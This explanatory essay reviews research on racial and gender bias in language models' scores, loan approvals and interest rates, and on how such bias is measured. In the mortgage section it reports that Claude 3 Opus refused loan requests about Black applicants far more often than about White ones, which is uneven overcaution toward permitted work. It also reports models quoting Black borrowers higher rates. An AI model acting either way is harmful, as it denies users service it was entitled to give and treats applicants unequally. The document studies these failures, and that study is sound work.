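# Do language model biases show up in numerical and tabular judgments?

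## How a language model scores a record and how bias in the score is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most people know them as chatbots, but developers and researchers also use them to assess job applications, loan files or company figures and return a rating, a dollar amount or a yes or no. Research on bias in these models has mostly concerned their language, such as whether a model links nurses with women or describes one group more warmly than another. Whether bias also affects these ratings, amounts and decisions is a separate question, and a more practical one for people applying for loans or jobs.

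Bias in a number is harder to notice than a stereotype in a paragraph, because a reader who sees a credit rating of 3 can't tell that the same file would have received a 4 under another name. The difference appears only when two versions of a case are compared, and often only as an average over many cases. Bias is harder still to notice in automated workflows that pass scores along without a person reading every case, which Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

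A bias audit tests whether a model treats people or cases differently for reasons that should not matter. A text audit measures stereotypes, associations or tone in what the model writes, or in which sentence or answer it prefers, while a decision audit measures the score, amount, ranking or yes-or-no decision it gives. This split roughly follows an older distinction, discussed in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024), between representational harms, such as stereotyping, and allocational harms, where a group loses out on jobs or care. A model can pass one kind of audit and fail the other. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that a model might associate "nurse" with "female" and still make even-handed hiring recommendations, or do well on stereotype tests and still change its verdict when the applicant's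 name changes.

### From a table row to a printed number

A language model takes text as input, so researchers first convert each table row into text, a step called serialization. The simplest method lists each column name with its value. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) presented a census record as lines such as "age: 24" and "occupation: Sales", followed by a request to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. *TabSHAP* (2026) put the same kind of record into one string, while *TabLLM* (2022) compared nine formats, including full sentences. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a bulleted list of short sentences, which they introduced by telling the model that the data described a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents.

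For single records, the choice of format seems to matter only modestly. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) ranked five formats across 32 datasets and found that the best placed 1.0 to 1.5 ranks above the worst on average, a smaller effect than that of fuller instructions or worked examples. Format can matter much more for whole tables. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) asked models to look up values in tables of 256 cells, written out either row by row or column by column. When the table had 64 rows and 4 columns, models scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row text. When it had 4 rows and 64 columns, they scored 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column text. Experiments that test how a name affects a score should therefore keep the format fixed.

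The model then processes the text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in its reply. If the question allows only two answers, a researcher can calculate the score from those probabilities. Cruz and colleagues labelled the answers A and B and divided the probability of one label by the sum of both labels' probabilities. They then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the two results, because models tend to favor answers in certain positions.

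Most users never see these probabilities, only the reply. The program commonly chooses each token by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely one, or by sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the choice is greedy. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) set the temperature to zero, gave the model each candidate's profile as labelled fields, and required a one-word answer, yes or no. With this setup, a yes at 51% looks the same as a yes at 99%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes such a verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it.

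Numbers with several digits are harder to read from token probabilities because a model may split them into several tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), some model families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, split numbers into single digits, while newer versions of Meta's Llama use one token for any number of up to three digits. A Qwen-type model writes 85 as an 8 and then a 5, so anyone who reads only the first token's probabilities will record an 8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding this mistake in a check of its grading model before scoring began. Dollar amounts are even harder to read this way because the decimal point and the end of the number, which determine whether a model means $9,000 or $90,000, often come late in the reply, as *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions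 of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) explains. The usual way to learn the full spread of an estimate is therefore to sample many replies.

The model's probabilities depend on the question format, so it would be a mistake to treat them as its real estimate and the printed number as a distortion of it. Cruz and colleagues gave the same models the income question twice, once as multiple choice and once as a request for a probability between 0 and 1. The average gap between GPT-4o mini's probabilities and the real frequencies was 0.24 with multiple choice and 0.05 with the request for a probability. Models trained to follow instructions tended to put nearly all their probability on one multiple-choice answer, even when the record left the outcome very uncertain. A demographic comparison made with one question format may therefore not hold for others.

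### The counterfactual swap

A group gap is a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups in real data, such as a model giving Black applicants a lower average rating than White ones. Because the groups' records also differ, the gap may come from the model or from the records, and we cannot tell which from the averages.

Economists faced this problem before language models existed. Researchers usually know less about an applicant than the employer does, so two workers who look alike in a survey may look quite different to the person hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided the problem by inventing the applicants, building on British experiments that go back to 1970. They wrote realistic résumés, gave each a distinctively White or African-American name at random, and sent nearly 5,000 of them in response to more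 than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago what race each one suggested. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. Because they assigned the names at random, the gap can be attributed to the names. It was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of work experience.

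Even so, employers treated the applicants equally in 88% of the ads, mainly because 83% of the ads produced no callbacks at all. An investigator checking employers one at a time would usually have found no difference in treatment. Another weakness of the method, and of later ones based on it, is that a name only suggests race. Some employers may not notice the suggestion, and a name can also hint at social class, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained their result.

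An experimenter can give a language model the same case twice with one detail changed, which is called a counterfactual swap. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, but a model queried in separate sessions carries nothing over from one to the next. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used this method on 70 yes-or-no decisions, from approving a mortgage to granting parole. Each decision had blanks for age, race and gender. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. A second set of prompts conveyed race and gender through names alone.

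Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran both kinds of comparison on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rated each application from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. With a pass mark of 4 they passed less often, and with a pass mark of 3 the groups passed at about the same rate. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones would not have shown whether the differences came from the model or from the pool of applicants. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and compared the ratings again. Any difference between versions had to come from the cues to race and gender.

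Swapping names can also miss bias, because a model might ignore names entirely and still score people lower for other signs of group membership in their records. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the gaps between groups barely changed, and models could still infer race and gender from what was left. A swap that finds no difference shows only that the model didn't respond to the cue that was swapped.

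### What the swap changes

Basu and Chakraborty test three kinds of detail that they think should not affect a model's judgment. The first is a cue to race, gender, age or another group trait, such as the name "Jamal Washington" in place of "James Smith". The change this causes in the judgment, with all else equal, is a demographic effect. The second is the stated source of a fact or request, which can cause a source effect (they call it authority bias). In their example, the model's advice on a company with the same revenue, growth and share price multiple moves from buy to hold when the analyst is a retail investor with a blog instead of JP Morgan's best analyst. The third is the wording of the same facts, such as "95% of patients survived" or "5% of patients died", and the change it causes is a framing effect.

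Source effects are the least clear-cut of these. A claim's source is often a fair guide to whether it is true, and a careful human analyst might also give more weight to the bank. The case for calling the shift a bias is strongest when the prompt already contains the underlying figures and the source adds nothing to them. It is weaker for some of Basu and Chakraborty's other swaps, which replace a credential from MIT with one from a state university, because many employers would consider that a difference in qualifications.

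Researchers also use "framing" to mean two different things. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their prompts in the first person, as formal bullet points, as lists of pros and cons, and with emotional remarks about how important the choice was, without changing the facts about the applicant. In Gaebler and colleagues' charts, "framing" covers variants that leave out the interview transcripts, move the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or add federal guidance on discrimination. Those variants change the information the model gets, and a sensible judge might well respond to that. Only rewording that preserves the facts can show a framing effect in the strict sense.

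### Measuring the shift

Take a model that rates applications from 1 to 5, and a swap of names that moves its probabilities slightly.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Probability of a 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Likeliest reply | 4 | 4 |
| Expected score | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| Pass rate with sampled replies, pass mark 4 | 60% | 55% |

If the program prints the most likely reply, both versions get a 4 and the swap appears to have no effect. But the expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, falls by 0.05 points, from 3.60 for version A (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 4) to 3.55 for version B. If the program samples its replies instead, the drop affects applicants, because version B passes less often.

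Answers with the same printed score often have different expected scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. When each answer was given its most likely score, 17% of pairs tied with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In roughly 70% of those ties, the better answer had the higher expected score. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that two different sets of probabilities can produce the same printed integer but different expected scores. Asking for a written explanation before the score reduced the problem in one respect in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests. It narrowed the spread of probabilities, which brought the expected score closer to the printed one.

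The flip rate is the share of cases in which a counterfactual swap changes the decision. In the example, it is zero with greedy decoding. With sampling, the two versions get different decisions 49% of the time (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55), but two runs of version A also differ 48% of the time, so a flip rate needs a baseline. Basu and Chakraborty estimated theirs at about 5% from 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that changing demographic cues altered hiring shortlists about as much as running the model again. A flip rate also doesn't measure direction, so it can be high even for a model that helps and harms a group equally often.

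Researchers compare acceptance rates to capture the direction of a bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports the difference between rates, where 0.05 means five more acceptances per hundred applications, the same size as in the example. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which in the example gives 55/60, or 0.92. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish this ratio, and a federal rule of thumb treats 0.80 or lower as a warning sign. The callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study differ by 3.2 percentage points and give a ratio of 0.67. The same gap between rates of 93.2% and 90% would give 0.97, so the ratio depends heavily on how many people pass. It also depends on the pass mark. If the mark in the example were lowered to 3, everyone would pass and the ratio would be 1.

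Comparing scores on different scales requires a common unit, usually the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary from case to case. The hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a shift of 0.05 points is about 0.04 standard deviations. That is tiny, although small average gaps can become larger gaps in selection when places are scarce. Tamkin and colleagues used a different unit, the logarithm of the odds of a yes. An effect of +1.0 on their scale raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. The same effect therefore changes the probability less when the answer is already nearly certain. The test requests in *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) often drew a near-certain yes or no, so the paper also reports its results without those requests.

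Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 55%, a researcher needs about 1,500 sampled replies to each version. With only 100, the result would usually be "no significant difference". A stricter approach is an equivalence test, in which the researcher fixes a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out any larger effect. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin at 0.090 rating points, the advantage for Black claimants that an earlier study had reported in charitable aid. In hiring they estimated an advantage of 0.047 points, and the equivalence test put the upper limit at 0.084, just inside the margin. The ordinary 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so the effect was small but quite possibly real.

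They also tested whether their method could detect a known bias by planting artificial disparities in a set of medical triage rankings. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, which is too wide to distinguish the disparity from zero.

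## Group gaps in predictions made from real tables

Many experiments give language models real records of people whose outcomes are known, such as past borrowers, and compare the predictions for different groups. These experiments also show how often the model is right, unlike name swaps on invented applicants.

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Eight were versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, and two were FinMA models, which had extra training on financial tasks. Each prompt described one applicant and asked whether that person was likely to repay. The researchers wrote the records in seven formats, some of them named after the projects that introduced them. An invented applicant would look like this in four of them:

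| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 45, sex: male, loan duration: 24 months, purpose: car} |
| GReaT | age is 45, sex is male, loan duration is 24 months, loan purpose is car |
| Text | The age is 45. The sex is male. The loan duration is 24 months. The purpose is car. |
| LIFT | A 45-year-old man wants a 24-month loan to buy a car. |

Azime and colleagues measured gaps between men and women in two ways. Statistical parity compares the groups' overall approval rates, while equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people whose recorded outcome was good. If a model approves 80% of the men who repaid and 70% of the women who repaid, the equal-opportunity gap is 0.10. They measured predictive performance with the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases.

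With the JSON format and no worked examples in the prompt, no language model beat logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to past records. The models often gave everyone the same answer, which makes a small gap between groups meaningless. Llama-3-8B had gaps of 0.00 on both measures in all three countries, but so did a baseline that rejected everyone.

The larger gaps are hard to interpret too. The largest were equal-opportunity gaps of 0.17 for a Gemma model on the US records and 0.16 for a FinMA model on the German ones. A baseline that guessed at random had gaps of 0.35 and 0.38 on the same records. Since random guessing favors no group and each test set held only about 120 to 290 applicants, the models' gaps could easily be noise.

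Azime and colleagues report that the GReaT and LIFT formats tended to raise F1 scores but widen the gaps, though the pattern varied a lot. On the Ghanaian records, one Gemma model did best with GReaT and a large Llama model did best with LIFT. On the German records, the FinMA models did best with plainer formats. One instruction-tuned Gemma model became fairer on the US records in some formats and less fair in others. No format narrowed the gaps in every case, and writing the records as more natural sentences did not reliably improve predictions.

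One possible reason format matters is the distance between a column's name and its value. The HTML and LaTeX versions list all the names before the values, so the model has to match them by position. When Ma and colleagues used a similar layout for whole tables, models that answered wrongly tended to find the right row but the wrong column.

Azime and colleagues then added two to eight worked examples to the prompt, balanced between men and women. F1 scores rose by 4.9% to 59.6%, with most of the improvement coming from the first two examples. The gaps did not shrink correspondingly. With eight examples, some formats produced equal-opportunity gaps above 0.10 on the Ghanaian records, and fairness also declined on the US records. When a model starts to distinguish between applicants, it can also start to distinguish between groups. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*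 (2026) reports a similar pattern for models without instruction training. On census income records, these models performed at chance with almost no racial gap, and adding worked examples increased both their accuracy and the gap.

### GPT-3.5 against a random forest

An earlier study, *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, found much larger gaps in GPT-3.5. It used Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness. Without examples, GPT-3.5 predicted that 6.5% of the women and 46.4% of the men earned more than $50,000. Among people who did earn that much, it identified 36% of the women and 84% of the men, an equal-opportunity gap of 0.48. The gap was 0.12 for a small neural network trained on the same dataset. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also had a much smaller gap than GPT-3.5.

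The reported accuracy and prediction rates imply that about 13% of the women and 30% of the men in the test data actually earned more than $50,000. GPT-3.5 predicted a gap of 40 percentage points, when the real gap was 17. A model that got every case right would still have a statistical-parity gap of 17 points but an equal-opportunity gap of zero, so a difference in predicted rates is not in itself an error.

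The study also used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that records whether they reoffended within two years. GPT-3.5 predicted that 40% of Black defendants and 82% of the others would not reoffend. On the third dataset, German Credit, it rated nearly everyone a good risk, so the gaps between groups were close to zero, but it was right only about half the time.

Fifty worked examples narrowed the equal-opportunity gap on Adult from 0.48 to 0.27. On COMPAS, they narrowed it from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same as the random forest's 0.20. Fine-tuning (training the model further on the full set of records) reduced the Adult gap to 0.07, below the neural network's.

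The researchers then reversed the labels on the worked examples, so that high earners appeared as low earners and vice versa. The gap on Adult almost vanished, at 0.04, and now slightly favored women. They took this as further evidence that GPT-3.5's bias came from pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of general text.

That inference is weak because reversing the labels also made the predictions much less accurate. Accuracy on Adult fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men, and on COMPAS it fell below 50% for both racial groups. Predictions that no longer depend on the records will usually show smaller gaps, whatever caused the original ones. On German Credit, reversing the labels widened the equal-opportunity gap from almost zero to 0.17.

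The test without examples is better evidence because the prompts contained no labelled records, so the gap had to come from GPT-3.5's earlier training and how the model applied it to the columns in the prompt. We can't tell from this whether GPT-3.5 relied on stereotypes or on a rough idea of real pay differences, but accurate knowledge of 1994 incomes would not have more than doubled the difference between men and women.

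### Proxies, labels and inaccurate predictions

Deleting the sex column reduced GPT-3.5's equal-opportunity gap on Adult from 0.48 to 0.27, which suggests that the model was using that column. The remaining gap is harder to explain because the records still included marital status and a "relationship" column with values such as husband and wife. Columns that correlate with a protected trait are known as proxies, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls simply removing the protected column ineffective because of them.

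Deleting race from the COMPAS records cut the equal-opportunity gap from 0.33 to 0.16, but the prompt still included a less obvious proxy for race, the risk category assigned by the commercial COMPAS software. That software is notorious for bias against Black defendants, and a language model could reproduce much of that bias just by following the category.

Removing every proxy would not be a good solution either, because a column such as weekly working hours differs between men and women but also affects income. A group gap alone can't show whether a model uses such a column legitimately or as a stand-in for sex. The loan experiments instead use counterfactual swaps that change only a racial cue.

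A model's predictions can depend on sex even when the gap between men and women is small. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examined conventional credit models that passed three standard fairness tests. The models still relied heavily on demographic columns, and education influenced their predictions more for men than for women.

The outcome labels can also be a problem. In the Ghanaian dataset that Azime and colleagues used, the label records whether the bank granted the loan, but the prompt asked about repayment. The data come from research on gender discrimination by Ghanaian banks. If a bank had refused a woman who would have repaid, a model that correctly predicted repayment would be marked wrong. She would also be excluded from the equal-opportunity comparison, which includes only people with a good recorded outcome. The dataset also has a column for the share of the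 requested amount that the bank granted, which nearly reveals the label.

A model can learn a group gap from its training data. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on credit and insurance records. In the German part of the training data, foreign workers received good ratings 75% as often as other applicants. The fine-tuned model recognized creditworthy foreign workers 25 percentage points less often than other creditworthy applicants. GPT-4, without this training, recognized them 29 points more often, and ChatGPT had a gap of 2 points.

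The results are weak evidence that GPT-4 favored foreigners. It classified only 54.5% of the German applicants correctly, while two models that apparently gave everyone the same answer scored 66%. When predictions are this inaccurate, gaps between groups may depend mostly on which mistakes a model happens to make. In Azime and colleagues' analysis of what influenced the answers, the loan's ID number had a large effect on the US predictions. They considered that analysis inconclusive, but an ID number should not help predict repayment.

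### Asking a model to meet a fairness criterion

Several teams have tried to close the gaps by changing the prompt. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) aimed for equal rates of positive predictions for men and women (an impact ratio of 1). Simple instructions, such as telling the model to ignore sex, helped some models but not others.

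A more elaborate method had a model predict outcomes for 40 people, compare the rates for men and women, and change borderline predictions if the rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. On the Adult dataset, this raised the impact ratio of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from 0.50 to 0.98, while accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On records of public health coverage, it lowered the ratio from 0.77 to 0.72.

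They also had models rewrite the fairness instruction 100 times, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. On Adult, this raised the impact ratio of the open model Mixtral from 0.51 to 0.95 and lowered accuracy by only one point. The smaller Mistral 7B improved only from 0.36 to 0.55. Worked examples raised Mistral's ratio more, to 0.93. For each person, they picked similar people of the same sex as examples, and varied how many examples for women and for men had a positive label. With enough positive examples for women, another model, Llama 3 8B, selected women more often than men.

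These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers measured parity on the test data when choosing the best prompts. Improving one kind of fairness sometimes worsened another. The best instruction for Llama 3 8B raised its impact ratio on Adult from 0.78 to 0.94, but a measure of how similar the error rates were for men and women fell from 0.90 to 0.79.

More recent models also respond to fairness instructions, but with a trade-off. The 2026 rewrite of *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small on Adult, COMPAS and law school admissions. Each prompt presented a batch of 12 people, six from each group, and stated one of four definitions of group fairness. A batch counted as fair if the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by no more than 0.2, which allows a difference of one person.

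Stating a definition increased the share of fair batches and reduced accuracy in all 72 comparisons. On COMPAS without examples, for instance, the share rose from 46% to 56%. Average accuracy without examples across the three datasets fell from 68% to about 58%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

Models didn't have to give up accuracy to be fair on this test. Half of each group in every batch had a positive outcome, so a model that got every case right would have met all four definitions of fairness. Mistral Small had the best group-fairness score on Adult, but its accuracy of 56% and F1 score of 0.28 imply that it predicted a positive outcome for only about one person in ten, which is largely why its predictions were more equal across groups.

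The models did much better when the instruction was to treat similar individuals alike. Chhikara and colleagues showed them two copies of a record that differed only in sex or race. The models gave both copies the same answer in 62% of the Adult pairs on average without a fairness instruction, and in 99% with one. However, both copies were in the same prompt, so the models only had to make two visible answers match. They couldn't do this for a lender that scores applicants one at a time. All three models were small, chosen to limit costs, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

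The balanced batches are another reason for caution. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompting methods looked 36% to 138% fairer on test sets with equal numbers of each group and outcome than on realistic test sets. They compared eight prompting methods, run mainly on GPT-4o mini, with eight established ways of reducing bias in conventional models. On realistic data from Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit card customers, the conventional methods scored 48% to 60% better on fairness and 11% better on accuracy. Using stronger language models did not reverse this result. Fine-tuning on all the training data helped, but gave no significant fairness advantage over the conventional methods.

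Models built for tables can also reduce gaps without losing predictive performance. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained such a model to make fairer predictions and tested it on 12 tasks from datasets including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The model's statistical-parity gap was 49% smaller than that of TabPFN v2.5, an existing model of the same type, and it ranked cases as accurately as logistic regression.

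## Loan approvals and interest rates when only the racial cue changes

Several lending experiments change only a cue to the applicant's race and compare the model's approval decisions or interest rates. This tests whether the model reacts to race itself, which gaps in predictions made from real records can't show.

### Real mortgage applications with a stated race

An early study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), used 1,000 real US applications from 2022 for 30-year mortgages on the applicant's main home. Each prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income and state, along with two common measures of risk, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios. The public data omit credit scores, so the researchers made six versions of each application, combining a score of 640 (fair), 715 (good) or 790 (very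 good) with a line giving the applicant's race as Black or White.

GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, had to reply with only a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. It approved 96% of the White versions and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. The average rate was 4.38% for White applicants and 4.73% for Black applicants, a difference of 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

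The gaps were widest for the riskiest applications. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap would cost a Black borrower about $34,500 in extra interest over 30 years. At a score of 776, the estimated gaps were only 3.7 points and 24 basis points. High debts and large loans relative to the home's value also widened both gaps. Part of the pattern in approvals may be a ceiling effect, because a model that approves nearly all strong applicants has little room to treat them differently by race, but interest rates had no such ceiling and showed the same pattern.

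Bowen and colleagues also converted the gaps into credit-score points. Black applicants would need scores about 120 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. A 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, reports the same gaps but puts these equivalents at 52 and 22 points. The approval figure depends heavily on the conversion because GPT-4 Turbo hardly used the credit score when it assessed White applicants. An extra 61 points raised their approval rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Converting at that rate would give an equivalent of more than 270 points, which exceeds the whole range of scores in the experiment.

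Real lenders seem to treat similar applicants more equally than GPT-4 Turbo did. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that differences in observable risk explain most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of that. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* does find that minority applicants have less access to loans than otherwise identical White applicants, but that they pay almost the same.

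In their revision, Bowen and colleagues matched approved loans to later payment records and found that Black and White borrowers fell behind about equally often, so a higher risk of missed payments did not explain the higher rates either. The model's rates for the two groups did not differ after adjusting for credit risk when the prompt left out race, but the model quoted Black borrowers substantially higher rates when the prompt included their actual race.

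Bowen and colleagues also report that GPT-4 Turbo's approvals matched the lenders' decisions 92.3% of the time when the prompt didn't mention race. This is weak evidence of skill, because the lenders had approved 92.1% of the applications, so a model that approved everyone would have done almost as well. GPT-4 Turbo recommended denial for only about a third of the applications that lenders had denied.

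The researchers then added one sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." This was the first wording they tried. The approval gap disappeared, and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. A second instruction, to comply with fair lending laws, removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

### The same applications in eight models

Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment, without the added sentence, on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

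| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |

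All eight models quoted higher interest rates to Black applicants, but three had no approval gap. Two of those three, the Llama models, approved nearly everyone, so their equal approval rates are very weak evidence of equal treatment. GPT-4's equal rates are stronger evidence because it turned down 13% of each group.

Claude 3 Opus also refused more requests about Black applicants, which the approval rates don't show. Even after up to ten attempts, it answered only 74.3% of these requests, compared with 99.6% of those about White applicants. Its refusals often cited the application's mention of race, but it rarely gave this reason when the applicant was White. A lender using this model would have had to process a much larger share of Black applicants than of White applicants in some other way.

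### Higher approval confidence and higher rates at once

Loan approvals can favor one racial group while interest rates favor another. Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models, which anyone can download and run. Their simplest prompt described a Black or White man who walked into a bank for a loan and gave a credit score between 500 and 850. The models had to decide either whether to approve the loan or what interest rate to offer. The researchers set the temperature to zero and allowed only a yes, a no or a number as the reply.

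Cook and Kazinnik found that, at credit scores below 600, a version of Mistral 7B was more confident about approving Black applicants than White ones but also quoted Black applicants higher interest rates. Both differences faded above about 650. Someone who looked only at approvals would miss the higher rates and conclude that the model favored Black applicants. Cook and Kazinnik suggest that past lending practices in the training data could explain the approval result, but they don't test this.

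A credit score alone gives little basis for a loan decision, so the researchers also wrote fuller applications for 197 invented people. These included income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, in combinations typical of real mortgage applications from 2019. The researchers asked only for an interest rate on these applications. In another version, they replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young, where almost no students are Black. The table gives the average extra interest for Black applicants in basis points, with negative numbers meaning lower rates for Black applicants.

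| Model | Credit score and stated race | Full application and stated race | Full application and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

More information about the applicant narrowed the racial gap in three models but widened it in Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+, so Cook and Kazinnik's conclusion that it narrows the gap does not hold for every model. With more information, Command R went from charging Black applicants almost a full percentage point less to charging them 0.23 percentage points more. A test with a very short prompt can therefore get both the size and the direction of a demographic effect wrong.

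With full applications and a stated race, four of the five average interest-rate gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that Popick's 2022 study of human lending found after accounting for similar factors. The extra cost fell unevenly across applicants. Llama 3.1 70B quoted the same rate to both versions of 83% of the applicants, but for the other 17%, it quoted the Black version a rate almost two percentage points higher on average.

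The gaps were smaller for every model when the racial cue was a university rather than a stated race. However, Brigham Young's students belong overwhelmingly to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so switching universities changes the applicant's likely religion as well as race. The two universities also differ in location and reputation, and a model could respond to any of these differences.

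The racial gap in Mistral's interest rates also depended on the role assigned in the prompt. Given only a credit score and a stated race, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when the prompt called it a White loan officer, and 37 basis points less when the prompt called it a Black loan officer. Given full applications, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a White loan officer and 7 as a Black one.

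### Equal approvals in Gemma 3, and what happened inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found almost no racial gap in approvals by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model trained to follow instructions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model could reply only with A for approve or B for deny. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names.

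Only 22 pairs (1.5%) received different decisions, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name. These counts give a rough 95% interval for the approval gap of 0.5 percentage points in favor of Black applicants to 0.7 points in favor of White applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann did not set a margin in advance, as an equivalence test requires, but their data clearly rule out a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's. How strongly the model favored A over B also did not differ by race.

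They then examined how the model represented the two sets of names. Gemma 3 processes text in 48 successive layers. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which the next layer builds on. Tripathy and Buckmann altered these hidden states in four steps:

1. They ran both versions of every application and recorded the hidden state after each layer at the last token before the answer, where the model brings together information from the whole prompt.
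2. At each layer, they subtracted the White version's hidden state from the Black version's and averaged the result over all pairs. This average difference shows which way a Black name moves the hidden state.
3. They ran 100 pairs of applications again. This time they multiplied the average difference by a number between 5 and 40 and added it to the hidden state at one layer, which pushed the application toward the Black average. Subtracting it pushed the application toward the White average.
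4. They counted how many decisions changed.

Researchers call this technique activation steering. Before steering, the model approved 32 of the 100 applications with White names. Shifting its activations for those 32 toward the average for Black names at layers 18 to 24, at the highest steering strength, turned nearly all of them into denials. The same shift had little effect in early or late layers. Shifting activations for rejected applications with Black names toward the average for White names produced hardly any approvals.

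The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 just before the last layer, then shrank to about 8 in the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race while learning to keep it from affecting the decision. To test whether the growth was just noise, they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, which turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength of only 10.

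I would put less weight on the growth than they do.

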